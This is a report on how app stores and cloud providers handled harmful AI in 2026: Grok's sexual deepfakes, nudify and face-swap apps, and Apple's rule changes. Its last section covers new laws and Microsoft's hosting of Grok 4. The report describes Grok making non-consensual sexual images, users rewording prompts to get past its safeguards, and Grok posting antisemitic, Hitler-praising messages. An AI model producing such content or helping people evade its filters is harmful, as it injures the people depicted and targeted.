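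The accord also keeps the earlier focus on developers. It describes every company as responsible for "developing its own technology safely", and none of its four points covers other companies' models running on a signatory's servers. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write industry standards, which could cover such models. But Amazon and Microsoft, which both rent out other companies' models, did not make this promise on 29 September.

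## App stores, Grok and apps that undress people in photographs

In January 2026 Apple privately threatened to remove the chatbot Grok from the App Store because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Grok's developer, Elon Musk's xAI, strengthened the safeguards, and Grok stayed in the store. Apple was enforcing its own rules, and the AI commitments it signed in 2024 did not clearly require it to do this for another company's AI product. Apple's rules worked much less well against nudify apps, which use AI to make sexual or nude images of real people from ordinary photographs. Apple and Google both banned these apps, but investigators found dozens in each store that January and more in April. In November WIRED reported that a network of more than 400 linked apps and domains had been publishing them for about a year.

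### The rules before Grok

Apple's rules on sexual content were broad and did not mention AI. The *App Review Guidelines* in force in April 2026, before changes that June and October, banned content that was "offensive, insensitive, upsetting" or "just plain creepy", including pornography. An app that carried material from its users had to filter it, let people report it and let them block abusers. Apple could remove an app without notice if people used it mainly for pornography or for objectifying real people. The rules also banned hidden features, and Apple had already threatened in its *App Review Guidelines* (2025) to expel developers who tried to trick its reviewers.

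Google's rules were more specific. According to the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*, Google banned apps that claim to undress people or see through clothing, even if the developer calls them a prank. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) adds that Google required apps that generate content with AI to prevent users from making banned material.

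Daffalla and colleagues argue that Apple's rules had a gap, because they prohibited apps that contained objectionable material but arguably not harmless-looking apps that could easily produce it. Apple maintains that its ban on pornography always covered apps that generate nudity. Even if Apple is right, the developer of an ordinary photo editor could read the rules without learning that the app needed a filter.

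Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's app review and wrote the guidelines, says he kept them vague, "gray on purpose," so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps and dishonest developers couldn't look for loopholes. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him as adding that this works only if reviewers tell developers what they found wrong.

### Apple's private warning

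Grok is built into the social network X, which xAI also owned, and has its own app. Around the start of January 2026, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in underwear or bikinis. Some of the images showed women being abused or hurt.

Estimates of the scale differ. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, cites about 3 million sexual deepfakes in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Daffalla and colleagues cite an estimated peak of 6,700 an hour. The two figures can't measure the same thing, because 3 million in 11 days averages more than 11,000 an hour, which is above that peak.

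On Thursday 8 January, X limited image generation to paying subscribers, according to The Record. The next day three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ben Ray Luján and Edward Markey, asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok until X had dealt with the violations (Reuters' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app* (2026)).

In their letter, quoted in *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X* from Ron Wyden's office, the senators wrote that inaction would undermine the companies' claims, "in public and in court", that their stores are safer than direct downloads. Those claims matter commercially because Apple and Google use them to defend their control over distribution. The senators also pointed out that both companies had quickly removed lawful apps for reporting immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security.

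Apple made no public comment, but it was already dealing with xAI or soon began to. It described what happened in a letter to the senators dated 30 January, which NBC News obtained and reported in April. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* gives this order of events:

1. Apple found that both X and Grok broke its rules and demanded a plan for moderating content.
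2. xAI submitted an update. Apple rejected it because the changes "didn't go far enough".
3. xAI submitted revised versions of both apps. Apple decided that X had largely fixed its violations but that Grok had not, and warned that it could remove Grok from the store.
4. After further exchanges, Apple approved a later version of Grok.

The Next Web also calls the approved version the second submission, so steps 2 and 3 may describe a single rejection of Grok. Rejecting an update left the old version of Grok in the store, as it had with the NHS contact-tracing app in 2021, so Apple's leverage over xAI came from the threat of removal.

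Neither Apple nor Google immediately answered a request for comment, according to Reuters' *Democratic senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app stores* (2026). X and Grok stayed in Google Play, and Google is not known to have warned xAI or rejected an update. It may have done so privately, since Apple's warning did not become public for over two months.

### What the warning achieved

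In January xAI restricted image editing to subscribers, limited the editing of pictures of real people and blocked image generation in some countries. According to The Next Web, Apple's demands explain why these changes were so inconsistent. But xAI also faced investigations by the British media regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general, and Indonesia had blocked Grok altogether. X had also introduced its first restriction before the senators published their letter.

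The best evidence for Apple's influence is that it rejected a set of changes xAI offered while all the other pressures were already building, and made xAI go further. However, this evidence comes from Apple, which had every reason to present itself as firm because it was writing to senators who had accused it of doing nothing.

The new safeguards helped but were incomplete. NBC News found that users could still get around some by rewording requests. heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* reports that images no longer appeared on the scale of a few months before. The Tech Transparency Project tested Grok for its April report, *Dangerous by Design*, and found that the app refused to undress women in uploaded photographs on both iPhones and Android phones. So Android users had the stronger safeguards too, whether or not Google had asked for them.

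The same investigators got a different result from another chatbot app in Apple's store, which used xAI's model to generate images. Given a photograph of a fully dressed woman, the app produced a topless picture of her. The developer, based in Tokyo, said he had "no idea" the model could do this, and tightened his moderation settings. Apple's warning had led to changes in Grok's own app, but developers who rented xAI's model had their own settings, and some were laxer. The App Store is also only one way to reach the model, since cloud companies such as Microsoft have offered Grok.

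Critics quoted by heise online argue that Apple would have been stricter with a small developer. Around the time the warning became public, Apple was blocking updates to apps that let people build software from plain-language instructions, because they broke technical rules. One argument for treating Grok differently is that removal would not have deleted the app from phones that already had it, and people could still have used Grok on the web with whatever safeguards xAI chose. By negotiating, Apple got a safer app for all its users. But because it negotiated in secret, other developers could not learn what Apple considered an adequate safeguard, and outsiders could not check whether Grok had met the standard.

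### Searching the stores for banned apps

The Tech Transparency Project, the research arm of an American nonprofit called the Campaign for Accountability, reported on a much wider problem on 27 January, while Apple's warning to xAI was still secret. Its staff searched both stores for terms such as "nudify" and "undress" and added apps from a list that CNBC had given them. They then tried to undress women in AI-generated pictures, using only the apps' free features. If an app had none, they looked at the ready-made effects it advertised.

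They found 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's that could show a woman naked or in very little clothing. Of these, 38 were in both stores, so there were 64 different apps. The analytics firm AppMagic estimated that the apps had received more than 705 million downloads and earned $117 million. Some were ordinary video generators or face-swapping tools with no filter, while others openly offered to remove people's clothes. Apple then said it had removed 28 of the apps, and Google removed 31.

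In April the group examined whether the stores were leading people to such apps. Its staff opened new accounts, entered seven search terms in each store and tested the top ten results for each term. About 40% of the apps could undress a woman in a photograph. In three of the Apple searches, the first result was an advertisement for a nudify app. Google twice showed a row of sponsored apps, many of them plainly pornographic. Both stores also suggested searches as the testers typed, and these suggestions led to nine more nudify apps in Apple's store and two in Google's.

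This time AppMagic's totals were 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue, and 31 of the apps were rated suitable for minors. Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven. Google said its review was continuing and that an outside body sets the age ratings. The table compares these results with those of the Cornell and Georgetown study by Daffalla and colleagues.

| Test | Apple's App Store | Google Play |
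|---|---|---|
| January 2026: nudify apps found | 47 | 55 |
| Removed after the January report | 28 | 31 |
| April 2026: apps in search results that could undress a woman | 18 of 46 (39%) | 20 of 49 (41%) |
| Removed after the April report | 15 | 7 |
| Cornell and Georgetown, May 2026: face-swapping apps that accepted every nude test image | 68 of 85 (80%) | 41 of 70 (59%) |

The download counts exaggerate the harm because they include everyone who installed a popular photo app for any reason. The group also counted images of women in bikinis, which some developers do not consider sexual. One developer told the investigators that when its app refused to make a topless image but then made one in swimwear, its filter was "working exactly as designed". Google's ban on apps that "degrade or objectify people" could cover such an image, but a reviewer would have to decide whether it did.

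The two tests don't show whether the problem grew or shrank between January and April, because the investigators chose the apps differently each time. Some apps did improve. At least three that had made nude images in January refused when the group tried again, although they would still put a woman in a bikini. One Polish developer released a stricter Android version on the day he answered the group's questions. But Android Authority's *Apple and Google reportedly point users to ‘nudify’ apps despite banning them* reports that new apps had appeared within months of the January removals.

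### The stores' share of the money

The Tech Transparency Project suggests that Apple and Google may have been less vigilant because they profit from these apps. Both take a commission of up to 30% on purchases inside apps. On the larger of the two revenue figures, the most they could have earned between them is:

$122 million × 0.30 = $36.6 million

If AppMagic's figure is what the developers kept after a 30% commission, customers paid about $174 million, of which the stores took about $52 million. The two reports cover some of the same apps, so their revenue figures can't be added together.

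The $36.6 million earned over the whole life of the apps is a small sum for companies of this size. If the two stores together earn $10 billion a year in commission, an invented figure that is probably too low, it would be 0.37% of one year's income. Advertising would add something, but much of the money came from customers who did not use the apps to undress anyone, so the income from actual abuse was lower.

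Commission therefore seems a weak reason for Apple and Google to tolerate nudify apps. A likelier reason is the expense of finding them. The companies would have to test every app that edits pictures, including thousands that do nothing wrong. The people in the pictures bear most of the harm, so a store has little to gain from testing until journalists or prosecutors hold it responsible.

### Face-swapping apps and their missing filters

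Such tests are fairly simple, as Daffalla and colleagues showed in a May 2026 working paper from Cornell and Georgetown universities. They searched both stores for "face swap" and collected 420 apps. They could not test 265 of these, mainly because the apps did not let users supply pictures of both the face and the body, would not run, or had disappeared from the store. They tried to put a clothed person's face on a nude body with each of the other 155, without attempting to trick the apps. They used four pairs of AI-generated pictures, which covered a man and a woman, each with light and with dark skin.

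Of the apps tested, 109 (70%) accepted all four pairs, 30 refused all four, and 16 refused some. Half of those 16 accepted only pictures of people with dark skin, which suggests that their filters worked less well for those people.

None of the 155 apps mentioned nudity in its store description. Apps were no safer if they were popular or if their terms banned abuse. Reviewers therefore learn almost nothing from a developer's text about whether an app has a filter, and have to try the app. Daffalla and colleagues recommend that the stores require such filters and regularly test a sample of apps. They also want lawmakers to protect reviewers who test apps in good faith, because handling nude test images could carry legal risk.

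Some developers may intend their apps to be used to make sexual images. The news site Indicator, in a report reproduced in beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores could be used* (2026), says that many advertise on pornography sites and social media to people who want such images, while keeping their store pages tame. Indicator also counts almost 60 million Google Play downloads of the unsafe apps.

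Of the apps tested, 80% were unsafe in Apple's store and 59% in Google's. If the stores were alike, a difference this large would occur only about 1% of the time. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that Google's explicit rule on AI-generated content may be the reason. They may be right, but they used one search term, which may have turned up different kinds of apps in the two stores. The Tech Transparency Project found almost no difference in April, although it used other search terms and counted bikinis. Even if Google's rule helped, 41 of the 70 Android apps had no working filter while it was in force.

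The study probably misses some unsafe apps because it excluded apps that only swap faces in videos. It also used AI-generated pictures, and an app that recognised them as artificial might have treated them more strictly or more leniently than real photographs.

### San Francisco's demand

By mid-2026, the app stores were coming under legal pressure. In May, 55 civil society groups asked the attorneys general of US states and territories to act against Apple and Google. On 16 July, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 face-swapping apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's. He accused the companies of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal deepfake pornography. According to TechSpot, he gave them 28 days to explain how they would comply, with possible penalties of at least $25,000 per violation. He also wanted them to stop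 processing payments for the apps' developers and to hold regular reviews to keep out replacements.

American law generally protects online services from liability for what other people publish on them, and courts have often extended this protection to app stores. *San Francisco Demands Removal of Nudify Apps* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the journalist Danny Bradbury, who explains that Chiu hoped to get around this protection by focusing on the companies' own role in handling the payments and taking a share.

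Google said that it had removed all five apps, suspended hundreds of others with nudifying features, and restricted searches for terms such as "nudify", which addressed part of what the investigators had found in April. Apple told 9to5Mac that it had removed three of its eight and was closing their developers' accounts (*Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*). It said it had told four other developers to fix violations or face removal, but did not say what it had done about the eighth app.

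Apple also said that it had "proactively rejected many of these apps". That may well be true, but nobody outside Apple can see the rejected apps, so the public record covers almost only the apps its reviewers approved. Apple announced removals in January, April and July, each time after an outsider had given it a list.

### Apple's new rules

Apple rewrote its guidelines twice in 2026. In June it warned developers that it could remove an app if they had no plan for dealing with content violations, and keep it out until they could show improvement (MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026)). The warning resembles what Apple had demanded of xAI in January, although Apple did not link the two.

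The changes of 16 October dealt with nudify apps directly. Apple described them to developers in a news item that appears on the same page as Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers*. There were three main changes:

- **Section 1.2, on content moderation.** Developers must now actively prevent and remove intimate images of people who have not consented, including images made with AI. A developer who has no adequate safeguards, or who does not fix a violation after a warning, risks removal.
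- **Section 2.5.19, on hidden features.** Developers may not show reviewers one app and then change what it does after approval. The penalty can be expulsion from Apple's developer programme as well as removal of the app.
- **Section 5, on exploitation.** Apple will remove apps that facilitate human trafficking or the exploitation of children, and will also block them from alternative distribution.

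Tsai, a software developer who writes about Apple, finds it telling that Apple responded to a failure to enforce its rules by strengthening them. Apple said its rules already banned both nudify apps and hidden features. The ban on hidden features had mostly moved from one section of the rules to another.

The criticism is fair for section 2.5.19 but less so for section 1.2. Many of the developers whom the Tech Transparency Project contacted seem to have been careless rather than malicious, and several added safeguards after learning what their apps could do. Such developers now have a clear instruction, close to the one Google already gave. A reviewer can also reject an app for having no filter, without arguing that an innocent-looking photo editor is "creepy". It is too early to say whether Apple's reviewers test for filters, but repeating the Cornell and Georgetown study would be a good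 way to find out.

Clubic, a French technology site, notes that all three changes impose duties on developers. None of them covers Apple's own search suggestions and advertisements, which had directed people to nudify apps that April. Apple declined to comment on the April findings.

Google Play also made policy announcements on 15 July and 29 October 2026, the second less than two weeks after Apple's changes. The University of Washington's *Apple Developer announcements*, a feed of news for app developers, gives only the dates, so it doesn't show whether Google changed its rules on AI images. Google had less need to, since its rules already named apps that undress people and required AI apps to block banned content.

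### Apps that deceive the reviewers

In November WIRED described a network of more than 400 apps and domains. WIRED, as quoted by Tsai, found that the apps were often presented as everyday services, such as language lessons or fitness coaching, but showed some users tools for making explicit images and videos from photographs. Some of the tools' ready-made scenes depicted rape. The network seems to have published its apps in both Apple's and Google's stores for about a year, at times dozens a week, and people could pay for the images through the two companies' own payment systems.

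The network was therefore active during both Tech Transparency Project tests, San Francisco's demand and Apple's changes to its guidelines. It broke Apple's old rule on hidden features as clearly as it broke the new one. Apps of this kind appear harmless when a reviewer opens them, so the simple test that Daffalla and colleagues used would have missed them. Tsai concludes that app review cannot prevent such deception, only punish it afterwards.

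Apple's own figures partly support him. The company said that in 2025 it had blocked more than 150,000 apps with safety issues and closed more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. According to Clubic, its reviewers found hidden features in 22,000 submissions that year. Apple also removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as games or utilities and then turned into tools for scams. If the two categories are comparable, Apple caught more than twice as many deceptive apps after approval as before it. These figures mostly concern fraud and don't separate out nudify apps. They also leave out the apps that Apple never caught, and the number of those matters most for judging its reviewers.

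Apple's success with Grok depended on conditions that this network did not meet. Grok was a famous product with one known owner, and anyone could test whether it still undressed people. xAI could not have relaunched it under another name without losing the audience that made it valuable. A developer who publishes dozens of disguised apps a week loses little when Apple removes one, and can publish another in the same store. Refusal works poorly against such developers because, as Kraakman argued, a gatekeeper must be able to prevent misconduct whatever the wrongdoer tries next.

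Closing a developer's account is a heavier penalty because it removes all of the developer's apps and makes returning harder, so it also does more damage when Apple is wrong. Shoemaker describes the developer of an AI photo app who lost an account over alleged dishonesty, although in Shoemaker's view the developer had done none of the things on Apple's list. Apple's notice did not identify the app, the version or the date. In Shoemaker's time, a separate fraud team made these decisions, and only for real fraud. He says that since about mid-2026 reviewers have been closing accounts themselves with no apparent oversight, so reviewers annoyed by a developer's repeated submissions also decide whether that developer was dishonest.

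## Laws that limit or replace an app store's choice

In October 2026, Apple announced that it would block some apps from alternative distribution. This power is fairly new, because until March 2024 iPhone owners could get apps almost only from Apple's own store. A European Union law then required Apple to allow other stores on the iPhone, and authorities in Japan and Brazil have since obtained similar changes. Texas instead requires app stores to check their customers' ages and get parents' consent, which Apple opposed.

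### What Europe requires Apple to allow

The EU's Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022, applies to very large companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers, including Apple. Article 6(4) requires them to let people install apps and app stores from outside their own stores. Apple may still act against outside apps that endanger the integrity of the phone or its operating system, and may offer settings that help users protect themselves, but it must justify each measure as strictly necessary and proportionate. The article makes no exception for apps that Apple finds offensive.

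Apple gives outside apps a lighter check, which it calls notarization. According to Domus' *Apple has “approved” a porn app for the iPhone, sort of* (2025), Apple adapted it from the Mac and uses it to look for security risks and malware. It works like this:

1. The developer submits the app to Apple, even if it will never appear in the App Store.
2. Apple checks the app against some of its App Store rules and signs it if it passes.
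3. A marketplace decides whether to list the signed app, under rules of its own. In the EU, developers can also offer the app on their own websites.

In its guidelines, Apple marks the rules that apply at step 2. The February 2026 version divides them as follows:

| App Store rule | Also applies at notarization? |
|---|---|
| No pornography, defamation or realistic violence | No |
| Apps must filter users' posts and let people report and block abusers | No |
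| Gambling apps need the necessary licences | No |
| No fake features, such as false location trackers | Yes |
| Medical apps must support their claims to measure health | Yes |
| No hidden features | Yes |
| No downloading of code that changes what the app does | Yes |
| Users must consent before an app shares their data, including with AI companies | Yes |

The guidelines give seven examples of objectionable content, but at notarization Apple applies only the one about false information and fake features. Most of the rules that still apply protect the phone's owner from deception, loss of privacy or injury. The ban on downloading new code also applies, and is essentially the rule Apple kept in 2010 when it dropped its other restrictions on outside development tools. Some of the rules that Apple doesn't apply at notarization protect other people. For example, an app without a filter may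 not harm its owner but could help them bully someone else or make fake nude images of that person.

Apple operates under different terms in other countries. In Japan, it worked with regulators on measures that include notarization, an authorization process for app marketplaces, and requirements to protect children from unsuitable content and scams. In Brazil, Apple's changes followed an agreement with the country's competition regulator.

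### The Hot Tub app

On 3 February 2025 AltStore PAL, an app marketplace for iPhones in the EU, announced Hot Tub, an app for browsing pornography. AltStore advertised it as "the world's 1st Apple-approved porn app" (post reproduced in Thurrott, 2025). Apple's own store would have refused the app. Steve Jobs said in 2010 that Apple had a "moral responsibility" to keep pornography off the iPhone (RTÉ).

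Apple objected that it had not approved the porn app Hot Tub, but had notarized it because it had no legal ground to refuse. It warned that such apps create safety risks for EU users, especially children, and would undermine trust in its products. It also said that the European Commission required it to allow the app on marketplaces such as AltStore and Epic, "who may not share our concerns for user safety", according to Engadget's *Apple is ‘deeply concerned’ about AltStore’s porn app* (2025).

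Epic, which makes the game Fortnite, has its own marketplace and had given AltStore a grant to help it pay Apple's fees. Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, replied that the Epic Games Store had never carried porn apps. He was defending Epic, not AltStore, but his reply also answers part of Apple's complaint, because it shows that an outside marketplace can adopt the same voluntary standard as Apple. AltStore's case rested on the word "approved". Domus thought that AltStore's developer, Riley Testut, had cleverly exploited the semantics of notarization for free publicity. But Testut had a point, because a user could easily mistake Apple's signature for an endorsement.

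The danger to children is hard to assess. Galaxus' *First porn app for iPhone annoys Apple* reported that Hot Tub did not appear to have any age restriction or parental controls. But the iPhone's Safari browser already opens pornographic websites, and Apple's guidelines recommend the web to developers whose apps don't suit its store. Hot Tub probably added little risk, except for children whose parents had filtered the web but not stopped them from installing apps.

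### How Apple keeps control outside its store

Apple can still extend a content rule to other marketplaces, as it did in October 2026 by blocking alternative distribution of apps that facilitate human trafficking or the exploitation of children. In the February version of the same guideline section, Apple warned that it would notify the authorities of such apps but did not mention alternative distribution. Apple calls the change a clarification, and it had already threatened to block alternative distribution for some other violations, such as hidden features or a VPN app that sells its users' data.

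A trafficking app does not obviously endanger the integrity of a phone, so the wording of Article 6(4) does not clearly support the ban. The Commission is unlikely to defend such an app, however, and Apple gains nothing commercially from blocking one. A ban on lawful content that Apple merely dislikes would be much harder to justify. Apple did not announce a similar block for apps that make sexual images of adults without their consent. It might still stop these apps by closing their developers' accounts, because a developer needs an account to get an app notarized.

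Apple also charges developers who distribute apps outside its store. On 1 October 2026 it replaced a fee per installation, which only developers of very widely used apps had to pay, with a 5% commission on digital sales in EU apps from outside the App Store. The same terms let more developers run marketplaces or distribute apps from their websites. A developer whose app Apple's store refuses can therefore still distribute it in the EU, but the app must pass Apple's security check and the developer may have to pay Apple.

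### Google's identity check for Android developers

Google is now adding a check of its own that covers Android apps from outside its store, which it presents as a security measure and not as a legal duty. The check requires developers to prove who they are, even if they never use Google Play. Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026) and its earlier coverage give most of the timetable:

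| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Google announces the requirement |
| March 2026 | Registration opens to all developers |
| August 2026 | Google launches hobbyist accounts and a route for unregistered apps |
| 30 September 2026 | The check starts at participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand |
| January 2027 | The check starts to extend worldwide, first at seven distributors and over the following months at every source of apps |

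The seven distributors are Google Play and the stores of Samsung, Honor, Oppo, Xiaomi, Transsion and Vivo. Techzine's *Google to require registration for Android developers, starting in September* (2026) reports that developers must supply their name, address, email address, phone number and a copy of their identity document. The campaign Keep Android Open says they must also pay a fee, accept Google's terms and provide evidence of the private key they use to sign apps. Google has put a new service on most Android phones to check whether an app's developer has registered the app, according to Help Net Security's *Google sets timeline for Android developer verification enforcement* (2026).

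Developers and users can avoid the check in several ways. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying or showing identification. Experienced users can install an unregistered app from a computer, or through Google's "advanced flow", which requires them to change certain settings, wait 24 hours and restart the phone. The Android Developers Blog (2026) describes checkpoints to resist coercive scams. A day's delay would help against a caller pressing someone to install an app immediately. Devices without Google's certification, such as Amazon's Fire tablets, are exempt.

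F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, considers the requirement a threat to its existence. It argues that Google is concentrating power over all of Android, and it has asked EU and American regulators to intervene. Developers of the Brave browser object that one company would hold a database of every Android developer's personal details. Keep Android Open argues that Google's update "irrevocably blocks" people's right to run software of their choice. That claim is too strong while the advanced flow exists, but Keverenge (2026) points out in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* that the flow deliberately adds friction. Users wait only once, not for every app, but a store would probably lose some casual users if it asked newcomers to change settings and wait a day before their first download.

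Google responds that registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installs. This suggests that few users will notice the change, but it is a poor measure of the harm to small stores, whose apps were always a tiny share of installs.

Identity checks establish who is responsible for an app, but they don't test what it does. Google Play has verified developers since 2023, yet the network of disguised nudify apps that WIRED described in November 2026 seems to have operated there for about a year. Verification may help more outside Google Play, where until now an anonymous developer could freely return under a new name.

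### Texas orders stores to check ages

Texas Senate Bill 2420 requires app stores to verify users' ages. Anyone under 18 needs permission from a parent or guardian to download an app or buy something in it, and developers must give their apps age ratings (Biometric Update's *App store age verification law back on in Texas*).

Supporters argue that children can evade separate checks in each app more easily than a single check at the store. Some academics are skeptical. In Stokel-Walker's *The Drive For Age Assurance Is Turning App Stores Into Childhood Regulators* (2026), Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics says app companies are shifting responsibility to app stores to avoid liability and spare their users the inconvenience of age checks. Apple objected on privacy grounds, warning that people would have to hand over sensitive information "just to download an app", even one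 for weather forecasts or sports scores.

A technology trade group and a student group sued Texas before the law took effect, and the case has changed direction twice:

- **23 December 2025.** Judge Robert Pitman blocked the law, nine days before its start date. He found that it restricted "a vast universe of speech" that states may not normally regulate.
- **28 May 2026.** A federal appeals court let Texas enforce the law while the court considered the state's request to lift the block (Digital Policy Alert's *Fifth Circuit granted Texas an administrative stay pending appeal* (2026)).
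- **4 June 2026.** The same court lifted the block for the whole of the appeal and said that Texas would probably win, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas App Store Injunction Remains Blocked, Fifth Circuit Says* (2026).

Both groups then asked the Supreme Court to restore the block, CCIA in its *Emergency Application for Vacatur* (2026) and Students Engaged in Advancing Texas in a parallel filing (2026). Apple's notices to developers up to early November mention no further pause, so the law appears to have stayed in force.

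Utah passed a similar law in March 2025, two months before Texas, with its main requirements scheduled to take effect in May 2026. California's law, signed in October 2025, is milder. From January 2027, whoever sets up a device will state the user's age, and the operating system will pass an age range to apps. The law doesn't require proof of age or a parent's consent for each download, so it raises fewer of the privacy concerns that Apple had about the Texas law. The Texas ruling does not bind the federal courts that cover Utah and California.

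### Did the age tools come before the duty?

In February 2025, Apple described the Declared Age Range API, a tool that gives apps a child's age range instead of a birth date. Utah legislators were debating their law at the time, and none of these three laws had passed. Google later built a similar tool, Play Age Signals, to help developers comply with the state laws.

Apple made age checks and parental consent compulsory in Texas only when the law required them. After Judge Pitman's ruling in December, it paused its plans for the state and left its parental consent tools available only for testing. When the appeals court let the law take effect, Apple applied age checks and parental consent to new accounts in Texas from 4 June. It kept its optional age-range tool available worldwide throughout, without a legal duty to do so, though probably with the coming laws in mind.

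Apple does not seem to require apps to use the tools to get into its store either. A developer who asked on the Apple Developer Forums' *Declared Age Range usage and requirements* page had found nothing suggesting that approval depended on using them.

A store that knows a customer's age still needs accurate ratings for its apps. Some of the nudify apps that the Tech Transparency Project found in April 2026 were rated suitable for minors, and a parent who relied on those ratings might have approved them. Michael Veale, a law professor at University College London whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, cites figures showing that Apple's reviewers have about 13 minutes for each app. Reviewers for Samsung's store averaged six minutes, according to a disclosure in a 2023 court case, and Veale says they usually don't open the app. If stores are to act as safety regulators for children, they will need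 to spend longer reviewing each app.

### Is safety a reason or a pretext?

Apple and Google both defend their control over distribution on safety grounds, and critics reply that it mainly protects the companies' business. Google's best evidence is its own finding of over 90 times more malware from sources outside Google Play than on it. *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) gives this finding as the reason for identity checks. Techzine reports a Google claim of 50 times, and even that difference would be serious if accurate. But the ratio doesn't give the chance that any particular outside app is harmful, and it groups a careful store such as F-Droid with links in scam messages. The finding is therefore a good argument for checking unknown sources, but a weaker one for treating all outside sources alike.

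Apple's refusal to allow pornography is some evidence of its sincerity. Apple has kept this policy since at least 2010, although it could have earned commission on a large and profitable business. The policy may still help Apple's business by attracting families, but that is different from using safety to exclude a competitor.

Critics can point to harmful apps in Apple's own store. In July 2026, reports revealed dozens of betting apps there that posed as simple games and utilities. The apps worked as described in most countries but showed betting features to people in Brazil, and many were accessible to minors (TuttoTech (2026)). Together with the nudify apps, these cases show that an exclusive store can fail to screen out harmful apps, the task that is supposed to justify its exclusivity. They don't show that outside stores do better, since Apple also rejects many apps that a laxer marketplace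 might accept.

The Mac shows that Apple can protect users without being their only source of apps. Apple has long allowed Mac owners to install software from outside its store, and notarization began on the Mac. This carries risks, and Apple said in 2026 that some Mac developers were using a permission meant for backup programs in ways that could expose people's files, messages and browsing history without their full knowledge. It planned stricter controls on that permission but did not require all Mac software to come from its store. Phones may deserve more caution because people carry them everywhere and use them for banking.

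Safety therefore seems to justify some kind of check on every app, but it is a much weaker reason for letting one company decide what every store may carry. It does not justify the 5% commission Apple collects on sales outside its store. Comparing European iPhones with those in countries where Apple's store is still the only one would test whether exclusive distribution prevents much fraud and malware. If it does, European iPhones should have had noticeably more of both since March 2024, after allowing for how few people use the alternatives to Apple's store.

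## Microsoft's decision to host Grok 4

In 2025 Microsoft took nearly twelve weeks to offer all its cloud customers Grok 4, a language model from xAI. It had added DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, within days of its release. The delay followed a scandal over antisemitic posts by the Grok chatbot and, according to unnamed sources, alarming results in Microsoft's own tests. Microsoft eventually published its finding that Grok 4 was riskier than the other models it sold directly, but still sold it, with a content filter on by default. By late August 2026 Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered a newer version, Grok 4.6.

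### How a model enters a catalogue

Microsoft's model catalogue belongs to a service called Azure AI Foundry in 2025 and Microsoft Foundry now. A prominent model from another company can go through six steps before it is fully on sale there:

1. **Commercial agreement.** The developer and the cloud company settle who runs the model, who bills customers and what the licence allows.
2. **Security scan.** Microsoft looks for malware hidden in the model's files, software vulnerabilities, backdoors and signs of tampering. This protects the computers that run the model, but a model that passes may still write dangerous answers.
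3. **Safety testing.** Testers, often with the help of software, try to get harmful answers out of the model.
4. **Default filter.** Separate software checks for hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm and attempted jailbreaks. Microsoft applies default safety settings to every model in the catalogue except audio models, and customers can adjust them.
5. **Model card.** The cloud company publishes a page on the model's uses and limits, sometimes with test results.
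6. **Staged release.** A few customers get a private preview, then everyone gets a public preview. Finally the cloud company declares the model generally available, meaning ready for production use.

Many models do not go through all of these steps. Microsoft runs the security scan only on its "highest-visibility" models, and its catalogue already held more than 1,800 models in January 2025. Safety testing depends on who sells the model. In a note on its evaluation tools, Microsoft says that it has evaluated the models it sells directly, which include Grok, but not the others in the catalogue, which include Anthropic's. Customers who choose Anthropic's Claude have to rely on Anthropic's tests or run their own.

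Amazon and Google say little about safety on their product pages for Grok. *Amazon Bedrock now supports SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 with Cross Region Inferencing* (2026), from Amazon Web Services (AWS), mentions logging, usage metrics and cost reports. AWS's model card, *Grok 4.6*, links to the licence terms, and Google Cloud's *Grok 4.6* lists regions and usage limits. None of them mentions a safety test or a filter as a condition of listing. But these pages don't set out admission policy, so both companies may test models without mentioning it there. Amazon does test other firms' models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

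### Two fast admissions

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Microsoft listed it "just a few days" later (Foley, 2025, *Microsoft makes DeepSeek R1 model available via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub*). Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* claims that the model went through "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations". The content filter was on by default, but customers could opt out. A few days is enough time to run many automated tests but leaves little time to fix the problems they find.

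Microsoft added Grok 3 to its catalogue on 19 May, during its annual developer conference. The week before, the Grok chatbot had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted, according to Jackson (2025), in *Microsoft Adds Musk's Grok Models to Azure AI Foundry, Risks OpenAI's Disapproval*. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a chatbot before a user's message. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) adds that Grok had also engaged in Holocaust denial that month. Microsoft went ahead despite the public scandal, and Musk appeared in its chief executive's keynote speech.

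### The antisemitic posts and the private preview

On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". eWeek notes that Grok 4 launched the next day. Willison (2025) explains in *Grok 4* that the posts came from the older Grok 3 after xAI changed its system prompt.

This does not necessarily clear Grok 4, even though businesses that rent a model usually write their own system prompts. Willison also quotes Ian Bicking, a programmer, who argued that a small change to the prompt could not push other companies' models into racism. If Bicking is right, the posts were evidence of lax safety work at xAI, and a cloud company would have more reason to worry because it cannot foresee what instructions its customers will write.

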